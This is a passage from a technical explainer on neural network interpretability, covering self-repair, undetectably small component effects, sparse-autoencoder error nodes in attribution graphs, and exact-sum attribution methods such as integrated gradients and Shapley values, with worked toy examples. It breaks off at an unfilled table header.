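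McGrath and colleagues offer another explanation, which they call conjecture. Updates during training may occasionally break a component, and a network that still works after such failures would learn more reliably. This would explain why a model uses parameters to protect against damage that never occurs in normal use.

Copy suppression explains part of the repair as a side effect of normal operation. A copy-suppression head attends to earlier occurrences of a token that the model is already predicting and lowers that token's score. When the name movers are removed, these heads lose the signal that directs them to the right name. *Copy Suppression* (2023) tested this directly by replacing only the part of the negative name movers' input that came from the name movers. The two negative name movers then paid almost equal attention to both names instead of singling out the right one.

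This leaves open why a model would promote an answer and then suppress it. Gupta and colleagues suggest that smaller models overshoot in their middle layers and correct this later. In the four smaller Pythia models, the logit difference read from intermediate layers rose above its final value and then fell, while in the two largest it peaked at the output. During training, the amount of suppression broadly followed the size of the overshoot. They did not intervene during training, so they cannot say whether the overshoot causes the suppression.

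Rushing and Nanda favour a broader hypothesis, iterative inference, in which each layer updates the residual stream to bring it closer to the answer. If several heads can make the same update, the first one makes it, and its output in effect signals to later heads that the update is done. Ablating the first head removes that signal, so a later head makes the update instead. In support, they report that backup name movers start to move names when given the input that the name movers normally receive. They also found heads that contribute less when their own output is added to their input, as if the update had already been made.

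Other evidence fits iterative inference less well. Rushing and Nanda's impression is that models do not compensate for the removal of previous token heads and induction heads, perhaps because no later head can perform the same function. *Is One Layer Enough?* (2026) reports something similar in TabPFN(2.5), a model that makes predictions from tables of data. After an intervention on one layer, performance sometimes dropped and then recovered in later layers, but usually not when that layer was an early one.

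Repair could also be an artefact of the experiment. An ablation can give later layers inputs that no real text would produce, and Rushing and Nanda warn that the way those layers respond may then reveal little about normal operation. Repair through normalisation seems to be such an artefact, but a test in a vision model suggests that some compensation is not. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) compares ablations with control disturbances of the same size at the same place, but unrelated to what the block had computed. Compensation depended on the content that the ablation removed, not only on the size of the disturbance.

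## Small contributions and contributions outside the measured components

A remainder can appear even when no two components interact, because a list of measured components leaves out small contributions and unmeasured parts of the network.

### Effects too small to detect one at a time

Suppose 105 attention heads produce a total effect of 3 logits and their individual effects add. Five heads contribute 0.3 each and the other hundred contribute 0.015 each, so each group contributes 1.5. A researcher ablates one head at a time on a sample of prompts. Each estimate has a standard error of 0.02, which is roughly how far it would move if the researcher repeated the experiment on new prompts.

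Each of the five large effects is 15 standard errors from zero. Each small effect is less than one standard error from zero, so the researcher can't distinguish it from no effect. The five large effects add up to half of the total, so a list of only those heads leaves a remainder of 1.5.

The small heads are easy to detect as a group. Ablating all hundred together lowers the score by 1.5, far more than the noise in a single measurement. Adding up their separate estimates also works if the errors are independent, because the sum then has a standard error of 0.02 × √100 = 0.2, and 1.5 is more than seven times that. But the errors may not be independent, because the researcher measures every head on the same prompts. In the worst case, the sum's standard error is 0.02 × 100 = 2. To detect each small head individually at two standard errors, the researcher would need about seven times as many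 prompts.

Most researchers apply a cut-off instead. With a cut-off of 0.04, or two standard errors, about 11 of the hundred small heads pass by chance. Their estimates average about 0.05, more than three times the true effect, because a small head passes only when noise raises its estimate. The list then has 16 heads whose estimates sum to 2.0, while their true effects sum to less than 1.7, so the remainder appears to be 1.0 when it should be 1.3. Researchers can avoid this inflation by choosing the heads on one half of the prompts and estimating their effects on the other half. A cut-off of 0.07, strict enough to allow for testing 105 heads, excludes nearly all the small heads, but half of the total effect is again missing from the list.

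Every head in this example raises the score, but noise alone would give about 23 of the small ones a negative estimate. In real networks, some components do lower the score. If 50 small heads each added 0.03 and another 50 each subtracted 0.03, ablating all 100 together would change nothing, and the five large heads would seem to account for the total. A list that included the helpful small heads but not the harmful ones would then add up to twice the total.

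In the indirect object task, Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured a fall of 1.44 for the 118 heads outside the circuit. This averages only 0.012 per head, but the figure includes interactions and may hide larger effects that cancel. A component's individual effect can also be small because another component performs the same function, which is a form of interaction rather than a sign that the total effect is spread over many components.

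### Cumulative ablation curves

To see how widely an effect is spread, researchers rank the components by effect, ablate the top one, then the top two, and so on, and plot the score. The curve drops steeply and then levels off if a few components produce most of the effect, but falls slowly if the effect is spread across many.

Munigety's *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) did this for the indirect object task in GPT-2 small, with learned features as the components. The features came from a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that rewrites an activation as a weighted sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. This SAE had 1,024 features and took as input the layer 9 residual stream at the last token of the prompt. For each of 16 names, at least one feature was much more active when that name was the right answer than when it was the repeated name. Munigety ablated the most selective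 of these features all at once.

| Features ablated | Mean logit difference | Prompts answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.71 | 100% |
| 1 | 3.60 | 98.4% |
| 3 | 3.54 | 98.4% |
| 5 | 3.47 | 98.4% |
| 10 | 3.32 | 98.4% |
| 15 | 3.33 | 98.4% |

Fifteen feature ablations removed only a tenth of the logit difference. Munigety concludes that the features contribute to the task but are not necessary for it, and that the network has redundant pathways for the task.

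The flat curve is weaker evidence for redundancy than it looks. Ablating a feature lowers the logit difference by an average of 0.67 on prompts whose answer is that feature's name, and has almost no effect on other prompts. If all 16 names are the answer equally often, the average drop over all prompts is about 0.04. Ablating fifteen features for fifteen different names would then lower the average by about 0.6, so the curve would have ended near 3.1 even without redundancy.

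Even on the prompts where a feature applies, its contribution of 0.67 is less than a fifth of the total. The rest comes partly from other features of the same activation. The fifteen name features together explain 31% of the activation's variance, while the twenty most active features on each prompt explain 95%. The name features therefore leave out much of the activation, although explained variance is not the same as effect on the output.

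The order of ablation also matters. Munigety ranked the features by selectivity, which was a poor guide to their influence. The feature for "Sid" was 321 times as active when Sid was the answer as when Sid was the repeated name, yet ablating it caused a loss of only 0.34 logits. The feature for "Jane" had a ratio of 19, and ablating it caused a loss of 1.16 logits. Across the ten features tested, the correlation between selectivity and effect was −0.56, which is suggestive but could easily be due to chance with so few features. The ranking also depended on the names. For eight names outside the SAE's training data, the most active feature was never one of the ten most selective, but one of three others.

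Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, measured a much longer tail of small contributions. They rewrote a one-layer transformer with 2.9 million parameters as about 331 million direct connections between tokens, positions, MLP features and output logits. In one example, the model has to predict "E" after "IN" to complete the word ACETYLCHOLINE. The direct route from the current token gives its highest score to " Mrs", the attention heads to "ely", and the MLP to "ATION". "E" has the highest total because all three routes give it a fairly high score. A list of only the top token from each route would leave out "E".

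Turner and colleagues then removed connections, starting with those that had the least effect on the output probabilities. Removing 70% of them raised the loss by only 0.01, and removing 85% raised it by 0.07, in a model whose loss is about 3.3. Most connections therefore have little effect on the loss, but the rest still number in the millions. From a random sample of 7,765 connections, Turner and colleagues estimated that 2.43% of all connections, or about 8 million, carry 90% of the helpful effect on the loss. Reaching 99% takes about 37 million more, for a total of 13.6%.

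It took about a billion tokens to determine whether each sampled connection helps or harms overall, because a typical connection helps on some tokens and hurts on others. Turner and colleagues suspect that a better set of features would concentrate the effect in fewer connections. If so, part of the spread comes from their choice of features, and a larger model with different features could have a shorter tail of small effects.

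### What a feature dictionary leaves out

An SAE never reproduces an activation perfectly:

activation = Σ (feature strength × feature direction) + reconstruction error

*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) explains why a dictionary needs so many entries. Networks appear to represent more features than they have dimensions, so the feature directions overlap, and a method has to recover them from their sum. Even very large dictionaries miss concepts that the model has. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby, 2025) cites a dictionary of 34 million features for Claude 3 Sonnet that had entries for only about 60% of London's boroughs, although the model can list them all.

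A small error also does not prove that the dictionary's features are the network's own. Shi and colleagues report that SAEs whose directions barely move from their random starting values score close to fully trained ones on several common tests.

A transcoder applies the same idea to a computation. It reads the input of an MLP layer and predicts the output through a sparse set of features, so researchers can trace how features in one layer affect features in the next. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) developed a cross-layer version, in which each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and writes to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. With 10 million features, its reconstruction error was about 11.5% for an 18-layer test model. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, the error was 21.7% even with 30 million features.

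These errors build up from layer to layer. When Ameisen and colleagues ran the 18-layer model with the transcoder in place of its MLPs, the most likely next token matched the original model's on only half of the test prompts. The test was fairly hard because they had removed prompts on which the original model was wrong or more than 80% confident.

### Error nodes

To study a single prompt, Ameisen and colleagues record the reconstruction error at every layer and position and add it back. They also freeze the attention patterns and the normalisation divisors at their values from that run. The adjusted model then gives exactly the same output as the original on that prompt, and the influence of one feature on the next is linear. They draw the result as an attribution graph, whose nodes are the active features, the prompt's tokens, the errors and the output logits. The edges into a feature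 add up to its input:

input to a feature = Σ edges from features + Σ edges from tokens + Σ edges from error nodes

If a feature's input is 5, and earlier features supply 3.6 and the tokens 0.6, the error nodes must supply the remaining 0.8. The contributions always add up to the total because the error is defined as whatever the dictionary fails to capture. An error node has outgoing edges but no incoming ones, so a researcher who traces an effect back to one cannot trace it any further.

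On unusual text, error nodes can hide almost all of the computation. In an example from Ameisen and colleagues, the model refuses a request for malware written with scrambled spelling and capitals. Nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words are error nodes, so nobody can trace the inputs to the refusal features.

The graph also shows only active features, so it can miss features that matter because they are inactive. Ameisen and colleagues compared prompts about known and unknown people and found "can't answer" features in Claude 3.5 Haiku that other features switch off when the question is about a well-known person. The model answers because these features are off, but an inactive feature adds zero to every sum, so leaving it out creates no discrepancy that would reveal its role.

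### Completeness and replacement scores

Ameisen and colleagues summarise how much is unexplained with two scores. Both start from the absolute sizes of the edges, scaled so that the inputs to each node sum to 1. The strength of a path is the product of the scaled sizes of its edges, and a node's influence is the combined strength of all its paths to the output.

- The completeness score is the share of each node's input that does not come from error nodes, averaged over nodes in proportion to their influence.
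- The replacement score is the share of the output's influence that runs all the way from the prompt's tokens through features. The remaining influence starts at an error node somewhere along the way.

This completeness score has nothing to do with the guarantee that attributions add up to the output difference, which the literature also calls completeness.

Suppose a token feeds a feature, which feeds a second feature, which feeds the output. Suppose also that 10% of the input at each of these three steps comes from an error node. The completeness score is then 0.9, and the replacement score is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 0.73. With ten such steps, completeness would still be 0.9, but replacement would fall to about 0.35.

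On an example prompt, a cross-layer transcoder with 10 million features scored 0.80 for completeness and 0.61 for replacement. Separate transcoders for each layer, with the same total number of features, scored 0.78 and 0.37. Path length probably explains most of the difference in replacement scores. On another prompt, the average path had 2.3 steps with the cross-layer transcoder and 3.7 with the separate ones. Raising 0.80 to the power 2.3 gives 0.60, and raising 0.78 to the power 3.7 gives 0.40, both close to the measured replacement scores.

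Pruning a graph lowers its scores because the removed nodes then count as errors. On one prompt, completeness was 0.58 with 27 nodes, 0.70 with 55, 0.83 with 137, and still only 0.87 with 236. The default settings keep about a tenth of the nodes and lower completeness by about 20%, so the diagrams researchers read omit many small contributions, in addition to whatever was missing from the dictionary.

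Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026), in *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution*, compared three kinds of SAE on 300 conversations with Qwen-2.5-7B. An ordinary SAE describes each token separately, a turn-averaged one describes a whole turn at once, and a nested one does both. The nested SAE scored highest on both measures and the turn-averaged one lowest. Yet the ordinary SAE reconstructed individual tokens slightly better than the nested one, with an error of 0.162 compared with 0.167, so a lower reconstruction error does not guarantee a more complete graph. Scores on both measures also rose with the length of the conversation, and Der and colleagues have not established why.

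Both scores ignore signs, which can make an account look better than it is. Suppose features contribute +10 and −8 to a node and an error node contributes +2. By absolute size, the error is 2 out of 20, or 10%, but it supplies half of the node's net input of 4.

### What frozen attention patterns omit

Ameisen and colleagues keep each head's attention weights fixed, so their graphs trace the information that a head copies from other positions but not what causes it to attend to those positions.

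For some behaviours, the main thing to explain is why attention heads attend where they do. In "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", the model should continue with "Sally". Induction heads attend to the earlier "Sally" because it follows the first "Aunt". The attribution graph for Claude 3.5 Haiku links the earlier "Sally" to the prediction but does not show how the second "Aunt" caused the heads to attend to it.

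More is missing from the graph for a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended. The graph traces the answer "B" to the "B" in the list of options but omits how the model recognised 1945 as the right year. Ameisen and colleagues later found three features active on correct options, and their interventions showed that these features are crucial to the answer, but they still do not know the full mechanism.

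The missing part would not appear in the error nodes, because the sums balance exactly when the attention weights are held fixed. It does appear when a researcher ablates a feature that steers attention. The heads then attend to different positions and the output changes, although the graph attributed little or no effect to that feature. This is one reason an account that adds up exactly for one run can fail to predict the effect of an intervention.

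Extending the graph to attention is difficult because an attention score is a product of two factors, one from the query position and one from the key position, as in the toy network M × B. The score must therefore be attributed to pairs of features, and the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of features. Freezing the attention pattern replaces this interaction with a constant.

### The shares in an image generator

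In *DifFRACT*, Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov (2026) give an unusually full breakdown of what their graphs explain. They studied FLUX.1 schnell, which turns noise into an image in four steps. One stream of vectors carries the text prompt and another the image, and attention lets them exchange information. Mazur and colleagues trained transcoders for both streams in the first 16 layers and chose 86 target features. They then divided each target's input, excluding constant terms such as biases, among its sources. The table gives the average signed shares.

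| Source | All 86 targets | 35 text targets | 51 image targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Features | 61.6% | 84.1% | 46.1% |
| Error nodes | 19.3% | 3.5% | 30.1% |
| Input vectors | 9.5% | 5.9% | 11.9% |
| Contributions below the thresholds | 4.7% | 0.7% | 7.5% |
| Contributions removed by pruning | 5.0% | 5.8% | 4.4% |

The features in the graph explain most of the input to text targets but less than half of the input to image targets. To limit computation, Mazur and colleagues traced the inputs of at most about 1,000 features per graph and also counted the features they did not reach as errors. Some of the 19.3% error share therefore comes from features that the transcoders had found, rather than from dictionary error.

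The threshold row is a real example of the effect illustrated by the hundred small heads. Mazur and colleagues dropped contributions smaller than 0.001. For image targets, this left a median gap of 3.10, compared with a median input of 50.5. It takes more than 3,000 contributions that small to add up to 3.10. Dropping small contributions affects image targets more, partly because the image stream has 1,024 positions and a feature's effect is spread over more of them.

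Mazur and colleagues then add up each feature's contributions over all positions, which preserves the total but can hide opposite effects. A feature that raises the target's input by 2 at one position and lowers it by 2 at another gets an edge of zero. Pruning can also mislead, because on some targets removing edges brought the sum closer to the true input only because the removed edges happened to offset what the thresholds had already dropped.

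The shares cover a single step. The features that supply 61.6% of a target's input have their own inputs, which include further errors, so a researcher can trace a smaller share of the computation back to the prompt. The targets also came from the paper's case studies and may not be typical.

A larger explained share did not lead to better predictions. Mazur and colleagues ablated features in the original model and compared the effects with the influence the graphs assigned to those features. The average rank correlation was 0.68 for image targets and 0.55 for text targets. The graphs predicted large effects about equally well for both, but ranked small and medium effects less reliably for text. Ameisen and colleagues report 0.72 for a similar test in a language model.

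### Structure in the errors

O'Neill and colleagues cite a 2024 finding by Engels and colleagues that a simple linear formula can predict a large part of the reconstruction error from the activation. The error is therefore not pure noise. The usual explanation is that the predictable part consists of features the dictionary has not learned, which researchers call dark matter.

O'Neill and colleagues test this structure in three ways. They fit one linear formula that predicts the size of the SAE's error from the activation, and another that predicts the whole error vector. Then they add the predicted error to the SAE's reconstruction and measure what is still missing. This remainder is the nonlinear error, which neither the dictionary nor a linear correction captures.

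SAEs trained only on medical text, using about 195,000 questions and the activations of Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters, explained up to 20% more of the variance than general-purpose SAEs. Their remaining error was also smaller and had less linear structure. This supports the idea that part of the error comes from concepts that a dictionary of fixed size is too small to include. But their coverage is narrower, because training on medical text does not reward learning the concepts of other subjects.

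The error can also have linear structure when no feature is missing. Some SAEs systematically underestimate how strong their features are. If an SAE returned 90% of every activation, the error would be the other 10%, and a linear function of the activation would predict it perfectly. Researchers therefore need to check for this kind of shrinkage before treating a predictable error as evidence of undiscovered features.

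### When the error changes together with the features

An attribution graph treats each error node as a constant. That is correct for the run that produced the graph, but an intervention can change the error, sometimes by more than it changes the activation. *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (Li, 2026) shows how this happens in SAEs that keep only a fixed number of features. For example, the public SAEs for Pythia-70M score each of their 32,768 features and keep the 16 with the highest scores.

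In a hypothetical example, an SAE keeps only one of two features. Each feature points along one of the activation's two coordinates, and an intervention lowers the first coordinate by 0.02.

| | Activation | Reconstruction | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | (1.01, 1.00) | (1.01, 0) | (0, 1.00) |
| After | (0.99, 1.00) | (0, 1.00) | (0.99, 0) |
| Change | (−0.02, 0) | (−1.01, +1.00) | (+0.99, −1.00) |

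The activation barely moves, but the second feature replaces the first, and the reconstruction changes by about 1.4. The error changes by almost the same amount in the opposite direction. A researcher who looked only at the features would conclude that the intervention had a large effect.

In the SAEs that Li tested, setting one feature to zero changed which features the next layer's SAE kept in 74% to 89% of cases, depending on the pair of SAEs. At the median, the features that entered or left the selection produced a change 1.25 to 1.72 times as large as the change in the model's own activation. The change in the SAE's reconstruction error cancelled the excess.

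Li also tested how this affects predictions of the model's output. A standard attribution graph holds the selected features fixed. Li's alternative, the margin graph, predicts the new scores and selects features again. On one pair of SAEs for Pythia-70M, this lowered the typical error in the predicted feature strengths from 0.74 to 0.12. Li then wrote the predicted strengths back into the model, left the reconstruction error at its old value, and measured the effect on the model's preference for the verb form that agrees with the subject.

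The margin graph predicted the features better than the standard graph but the output worse. Its output predictions were off by 0.285 logits on average, compared with 0.146 for the standard graph and 0.237 for predicting no change at all. The margin graph correctly includes the large swap between features but leaves out the change in the error that cancels it, while the standard graph leaves out both. An experimenter who ablates features while holding the error nodes fixed can run into the same problem and may measure a remainder that the original network does not have.

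The size of the problem depends on how the dictionary selects its features. In a pair of SAEs where feature activations rise gradually from zero, the features that switched on or off produced a change only 4.5% as large as the change in activation. The transcoders of Ameisen and colleagues have a threshold at which features switch on abruptly, but Li did not test transcoders. The output test also covered only one task in a very small model.

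Features just below the cut-off also help explain why two SAEs for the same model can produce different graphs. Li trained SAEs from different random starting points and translated the graph of one into the features of another. The translation recovered 85% of the original graph with all of the second SAE's features, but only 47% with just its selected features. Adding back the 10% of unselected features closest to the cut-off made up 73% of the difference, while adding back a random 10% made up 11%.

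## Attribution methods whose parts always sum to the total

An attribution graph makes its sums balance by adding error nodes for whatever the features fail to explain. Other methods have the exact-sum property, meaning that their scores always add up to the difference between the model's output on the input and its output on a reference input, the baseline. Because these methods divide the whole difference among the components, each component's score has to include part of the interactions it is involved in.

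Liu, Faragalla and colleagues (2026), in *Revealing Pathway Interactions in Network Computations with Complete Path Contribution*, use a small example that shows what there is to divide:

d = a + b − ab

The OR circuit from earlier computes a + b − ab. When both inputs are 1 and their baselines are 0, the output is 1, compared with 0 at the baseline, so the total effect is 1. Setting a to 0 leaves the output at 0 + 1 − 0 = 1, and setting b to 0 also leaves it at 1, so the two removal effects sum to 0. Adding either input alone to the baseline raises the output from 0 to 1, so those two effects sum to 2.

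In the formula a + b − ab, a contributes 1, b contributes 1 and the shared term −ab contributes −1. Integrated gradients and Shapley values, two widely used methods whose parts always sum to the total, both assign half of the shared term to each input, so each input gets 1 − 1/2 = 1/2.

### Integrated gradients, conductance and Shapley values

Integrated gradients, which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan introduced in 2017, moves the input in a straight line from the baseline x′ to the actual input x. It adds up how the output responds to each input coordinate along the way:

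IG_i = (x_i − x′_i) × ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂x_i dα, with the derivative taken at x′ + α(x − x′)

In the example, a and b both equal α at every point on the line. The slope of d with respect to a is 1 − b, which falls from 1 at the baseline to 0 at the input and averages 1/2.

The scores sum exactly to f(x) − f(x′) because of the chain rule. At each point on the line, the contributions of all coordinates add up to the rate at which the output changes as α grows. Integrating that rate from α = 0 to α = 1 gives the total change in output.

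Neuron conductance applies the same idea to a hidden neuron j with activation A_j, where y is the output:

conductance_j = ∫₀¹ (∂y/∂A_j) × (dA_j/dα) dα

The first factor measures how the output responds to the neuron, and the second measures how the neuron responds to the changing input. The conductances of all neurons in a layer sum to the total if every route from input to output passes through that layer. In a transformer, the residual stream bypasses the heads, so the bypass has to be counted as one more component. Adding the conductances of two successive layers would count the same effect twice.

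The Shapley value comes from game theory and needs no gradients. Suppose we restore the components one at a time in a random order and record how much the score rises at each step. A component's Shapley value is its average gain over all possible orders:

φ_i = Σ [|S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

Here v(S) is the score when the components in S are restored and the rest are at baseline, n is the number of components, and the sum runs over every set S that does not contain i. In any single order, the gains add up to the total because each step starts where the last one ended. The averages therefore add up to the total too. In the example, whichever input comes first gains 1 and the other gains 0.

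The Shapley value splits every interaction equally among its members. In terms of the subset expansion,

φ_M = E(M) + Σ xINT(T) / |T|

where the sum runs over every group T that contains M. For the toy network M × B, with both at 1 in the corrupted run and at 2 and 3 in the clean run, this gives M a score of 3 − 2/2 = 2 and B a score of 4 − 2/2 = 3.

Integrated gradients gives the same scores here, but it does not always agree with the Shapley value. For the output a²b at a = b = 1, again with a zero baseline, each input has a Shapley value of 1/2 because neither input changes the output alone. Integrated gradients gives 2/3 to a and 1/3 to b, because the output is twice as sensitive to a along the line. The two methods agree when the function is linear in each input with the others held fixed. Exact Shapley values for the 144 heads of GPT-2 small would require evaluating 2¹⁴⁴ combinations,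 so researchers have to sample. Integrated gradients needs one backward pass per step along the line.

### What a share does not predict

Attributions can sum exactly to the total even if changing a component alone would not produce its assigned effect. In the example, a has a share of 1/2, but removing a has an effect of 0 and adding it to the baseline has an effect of 1. Integrated gradients follows a line that never passes through a state in which a is absent and b is intact.

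Different kinds of circuit can also produce the same shares. Additive, OR, AND and majority circuits with three components respond very differently when components are removed, but every component has a Shapley value of 1/3 in all four.

More than one split can satisfy the exact-sum property. If we always credited a before b, a would get 1 and b would get 0, which also sums to 1. Choosing between splits requires another principle, such as treating interchangeable components equally.

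*Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) scores each attention head by how far its output points towards one answer over another, and sums these scores over sets of heads. It does not assume that either the individual scores or their sums decompose the effect of an intervention, because normalisation and later components can be nonlinear.

### Contributions of whole paths

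Liu and colleagues extend integrated gradients from single neurons to paths, each of which runs from one input coordinate through one neuron per layer to the output. The contribution of a path is

C(path) = ∫₀¹ (product of the derivatives along the path) × (rate of change of its input) dα

Each derivative measures how strongly one neuron responds to the neuron before it. By the chain rule, the output's rate of change is the sum over all paths of the product of the derivatives along each path, so the path contributions add up to the output difference.

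The sums are exact at every level of grouping. The contributions of all paths that start at one input coordinate add up to its integrated gradient, and those of all paths through one neuron add up to that neuron's conductance. The contribution of any larger part of the network is the sum over its paths. Lu and colleagues defined the same path quantity in 2020, and Liu and colleagues add the hierarchy of exact sums and a search for the strongest paths. An earlier method from *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition* (Melander, Alaoui and colleagues, 2026) works one layer at a time and sums neuron contributions within each channel of an image classifier.

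In the small example, suppose a and b each reach d directly and also through a unit c that computes their product. The table shows the four paths at a = b = 1. Removing the path from a through c, for instance, means that c receives a's baseline value while d still receives a's true value directly.

| Path | Path contribution | Effect of removing only this path | Effect of keeping only this path |
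|---|---|---|---|
| a → d | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| a → c → d | −0.5 | −1 | 0 |
| b → c → d | −0.5 | −1 | 0 |
| b → d | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Sum | 1 | 0 | 2 |

The share of 1/2 for a is the sum of a direct contribution of 1 and a contribution of −1/2 through c. At a = −1 and b = 2, the two paths from a contribute −1 and +1, so a's share is zero even though a is active.

#### Finding the strongest paths

A digit classifier with 784 input pixels and three hidden layers of 128 neurons has 1.6 billion paths to each output. With twelve hidden layers, it has about 1.5 × 10²⁸. The integral makes each path's contribution a sum of products, one per integration step, and these products may have different signs. Finding the strongest paths is therefore not a standard longest-route problem, as it would be if each contribution were a single product.

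Liu and colleagues build paths forward from the input. For each unfinished path, they calculate an upper limit on the size of any complete path that begins with it. To do this, they multiply the product so far by the largest possible product for the rest of the route at every integration step, and add up the results. The search always extends the unfinished path with the highest limit. Once a complete path is at least as large as every remaining limit, no undiscovered path can be larger.

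The search took 11 minutes on a laptop to find the 100,000 strongest paths through the twelve-layer network. It isn't guaranteed to stay fast in deeper networks, and memory is a problem in wider ones. For GPT-2 small, the neuron-level derivatives between a single pair of layers would take up 2.5 terabytes.

#### Small totals made of large parts

In the three-layer digit classifier, Liu and colleagues found a neuron that is active on images of the digit 3 but contributes almost nothing to the logit for 3. Its downstream paths could all be weak, or they could be strong and cancel, and the neuron's conductance would be the same either way. In this case, the 16,384 paths from the neuron to the logit had large positive and negative totals that almost cancelled.

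They then compared gross and net contributions for all the neurons of the first hidden layer, across every combination of digit and logit. The gross contribution adds up the sizes of the parts and ignores their signs. The ratio of gross to net was roughly three times as high for paths as for single connections, and networks trained from three random seeds gave nearly the same result. Some increase is unsurprising because dividing a sum more finely can never reduce its gross size, but a threefold increase is substantial. Some neurons, however, had a small net effect because all their paths were weak.

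The output difference was also concentrated in a small share of the 1.6 billion paths. Fewer than 0.1% of them, which is still up to 1.6 million paths, accounted for half of the difference. Reaching half took about 1% of the connections in a layer or nearly 10% of its neurons.

Path contributions predicted the effects of interventions well in this network. Liu and colleagues patched each of the neuron's 100 strongest paths in 3,001 contexts. In most of these contexts, they also set a random selection of the other 127 neurons in its layer to their baseline values. The contributions closely matched the patching effects, and the differences were much smaller than many of the variations between contexts. The effect of patching all the positive paths or all the negative paths at once also nearly matched the sum of their contributions. However, a three-layer digit classifier is a fairly easy case,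 and its ReLU neurons make it linear over whole regions of inputs.

Liu and colleagues also applied the method to pairs of layers in ViT-B/16, an image transformer. Paths through a head in both layers made a small net contribution, again because positive and negative parts of similar size nearly cancelled. How closely the contributions sum to the output difference depends on the accuracy of the numerical integration. For images of pill bottles, the sum missed the output difference by 1.8% with 128 integration steps and by 0.2% with 512.

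### How the baseline changes the shares

The baseline determines both the total and how a method divides it. The table shows results for four baselines on the toy network M × B, whose clean run has M = 2, B = 3 and a score of 6. Integrated gradients and Shapley values divide the total in the same way for this network.

| Baseline | Total | M's share | B's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| M = 1, B = 1 | 5 | 2 | 3 |
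| M = 0, B = 0 | 6 | 3 | 3 |
| M = 2, B = 0 | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| M = 3, B = 1 | 3 | −2 | 5 |

M has the same activation in the clean run in all four rows, but its share ranges from −2 to 3. In the last row, M falls from 3 on the baseline to 2 on the input, so its share is negative. A component with the same activation on the baseline and the input gets a share of zero, however much the output depends on it. All four rows sum exactly, so we cannot use the sums to choose a baseline, and as Liu and colleagues point out, changing the baseline changes the question being answered.

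The same reversal occurred in the digit classifier. Replacing a black baseline image with a grey, white or average one left most of the strongest paths unchanged, with overlap generally above 80%. Nearly all of these paths kept their signs on most images, but on a few images nearly all of them flipped. On those few images, the neuron's activation lay between its values on the two baselines. The comparison excludes nearly half of the images because the neuron was inactive along the whole line from baseline to image, which made every path contribution zero.

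The points between the baseline and the input also matter. The midpoint between a black image and a digit is a dimmer digit, which a classifier can handle, but the midpoint between two word vectors may not be a vector that a language model ever receives as input.

### Scores for pairs and larger groups

Interaction indices give groups of components their own scores, so that an interaction does not have to disappear into the shares of individual components. For a pair, they start from the amount by which restoring one component changes the gain from restoring the other:

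Δ_ij(S) = v(S ∪ {i, j}) − v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S ∪ {j}) + v(S)

The Shapley interaction index averages this over every context S:

SII_ij = Σ [|S|! × (n − |S| − 2)! / (n − 1)!] × Δ_ij(S)

Shapley values already sum to the total, so adding this index's pair scores to them gives a different sum. A variant called k-SII corrects the scores so that they sum to the total.

The scores from the Shapley-Taylor index always sum exactly to the total. The researcher chooses the largest group size that can have its own score. Each smaller group's score is its interaction measured from the baseline, and each larger group's interaction is split equally among the groups of the chosen size within it. Faith-SHAP instead fits a formula, with terms for groups up to the chosen size, to the measured scores of all sets of components. The formula must match the measured score exactly when all components are present and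 when none are.

The three-way XOR from the earlier example, which outputs 1 when an odd number of its three inputs are 1, shows how much these choices matter. If random bits replace the missing inputs, v is 1/2 for every set except the full one. On an input whose output is 1, the total is therefore +1/2, and all of it comes from the interaction among all three inputs.

| Method | Each single input | Each pair | Triple | Sum |
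|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley-Taylor or Faith-SHAP, groups up to three | 0 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Shapley value | 1/6 | none | none | 1/2 |
| Shapley-Taylor, groups up to two | 0 | 1/6 | none | 1/2 |
| k-SII or Faith-SHAP, groups up to two | −1/12 | 1/4 | none | 1/2 |

Aghilar and colleagues prove that some indices return zero for every pair, while others return plus or minus one quarter, with the sign depending on the XOR's output. The Shapley interaction index returns one quarter because it gives equal weight to contexts that contain the third input, where Δ_ij is 1/2, and contexts that do not, where Δ_ij is 0.

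They describe indices of the first kind as faithful and place Faith-SHAP among them. But as the table shows, Faith-SHAP returns zero only when it is allowed to give the triple its own score. When pairs are the largest groups it scores, it also returns a quarter. A reader with only the pair scores cannot tell whether a quarter is a real pairwise interaction or a share of a larger interaction.

Aghilar and colleagues also trained small networks on the XOR function and compared their interaction measures with the standard pair indices. Their measures were more than 300 times as large as every index tested. By their theorem, the ratio for the Shapley interaction index should be about 2. The ratio may be so much larger because positive and negative index values cancelled when averaged over inputs, so it is weak evidence of how much information the indices lose on a single input.

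### Unique, redundant and synergistic parts

Aghilar and colleagues argue that one signed number per pair cannot describe how components cooperate, and propose three numbers per component. They measure how much restoring a component improves the result for every combination of the other components. The three numbers are the smallest gain, the largest gain, and the gain when the component is restored alone.

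unique = smallest gain

redundant = gain alone − smallest gain

synergistic = largest gain − gain alone

The circuits with two components show what the split adds.

| Circuit | Shapley value of each component | Unique | Redundant | Synergistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Additive | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| OR | 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| AND | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The three parts sum to the component's largest gain, not to its share of the total. In the OR and AND circuits, the parts of both components add up to 2, twice the total effect. The split describes each component more fully, but the parts of all the components are no longer guaranteed to sum to the total.

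For the ten heads of the indirect object circuit described earlier, the gain is the rise in logit difference, averaged over 30 prompts in each of five random samples. The table shows six of the heads.

| Head | Role | Gain alone | Unique | Redundant | Synergistic |
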